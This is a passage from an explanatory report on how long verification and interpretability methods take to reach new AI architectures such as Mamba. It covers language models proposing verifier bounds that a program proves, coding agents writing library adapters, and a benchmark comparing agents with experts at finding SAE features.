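Past lags may overstate future delays, because a company with a finished product waiting would have a strong reason to pay for the missing tool. The first verifier for Mamba, for example, could probably have appeared more than two years earlier. But a company in a hurry might accept a tool that runs but gives misleading answers, so someone independent would have to test it. Outside researchers would also need access to the model before release.

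The developer would bear most of the cost of a delay through lost sales, and customers would wait longer for a better model. Competitors that didn't wait would gain, which is the main argument for applying such a rule to every developer. The evidence for this option is indirect because it comes from how long methods took when no release depended on them.

### Using AI to adapt the methods

A shorter lag would make all these choices easier. AI coding agents can already do some of the work of adapting methods to new architectures, particularly where software can check the result.

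In verification, for example, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) used language models to write the bounds that a verifier needs for each operation (*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*). One such operation was HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and a straight line in between. They knew of no published HardSigmoid bounds for their verification method that were valid for every input range.

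A language model proposes bounds, and a separate program tries to prove that they always hold. Suppose the model proposes the middle line, $x/6+1/2$, as a lower bound everywhere. At $x=4$ the line gives 1.17, but the function is only 1, so the bound is wrong. The program returns a counterexample like this one and a score for how badly the bound fails, and the language model tries again. The system accepts only bounds that the program has proved, so a mistake by the language model wastes time but can't produce a false guarantee.

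Using an open model, Llama 4 Maverick, the system found valid bounds for HardSigmoid. Its bounds on common functions were about as good as those human experts had written by hand. This could shorten the wait for a new architecture's first verifier, but valid bounds can still be too loose to be useful, as happened with Mamba. A router that jumps between expert subnetworks would also remain difficult to verify.

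Software support is also getting faster. Hugging Face's *How I contributed a new model to the Transformers library using Codex* (2026) describes using a coding agent to add a model, a job that once took several weeks to months of spare time by hand. TransformerLens 3.0 needs only a short adapter for each new architecture, and Larson hopes this will let the library keep up with new models. Contributors then used Claude Fable 5 to write adapters for more than 25 architectures in one batch, including a state-space model and a hybrid.

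Comparing each adapter's output with the original model's provided a way to check the adapter, and it also exposed old bugs in the library. Some of the largest models still needed testing on bigger machines. Volunteers and maintainers do most of the work, which includes reviewing the code. The time saved may be small compared with the total delay before methods reach a new architecture, because missing software doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for Mamba.

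Agents would help more if they could do the research itself. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents 131,072 SAE features from a Gemma language model and asked them to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing. The agents wrote their own test sentences and saw which features became active.

| Measure | Best agent | Expert's choice |
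|---|---|---|
| Telling the concept from similar text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were nearly as good as experts at finding a feature that responds to the right text, but much worse at finding one that changes what the model writes. The comparison slightly favors the experts. The agents' search tool reported only which features were active, so they couldn't try steering before they submitted an answer, while some of the experts' features came from a public list of features already used for steering. But Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements, which a better tool wouldn't necessarily fix. The agents used GPT-5.6 and other models of that generation, so newer ones may do better.

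An expert had already chosen a feature for each of the 20 tasks, whereas a new architecture would have no such answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that even where human explanations exist, an agent's apparent agreement with them can be misleading. The agent might remember a published result, for example. Researchers who use agents on a new architecture will therefore need to test the explanations directly, for instance by changing the part of the network that an agent described and checking whether the output changes as predicted.
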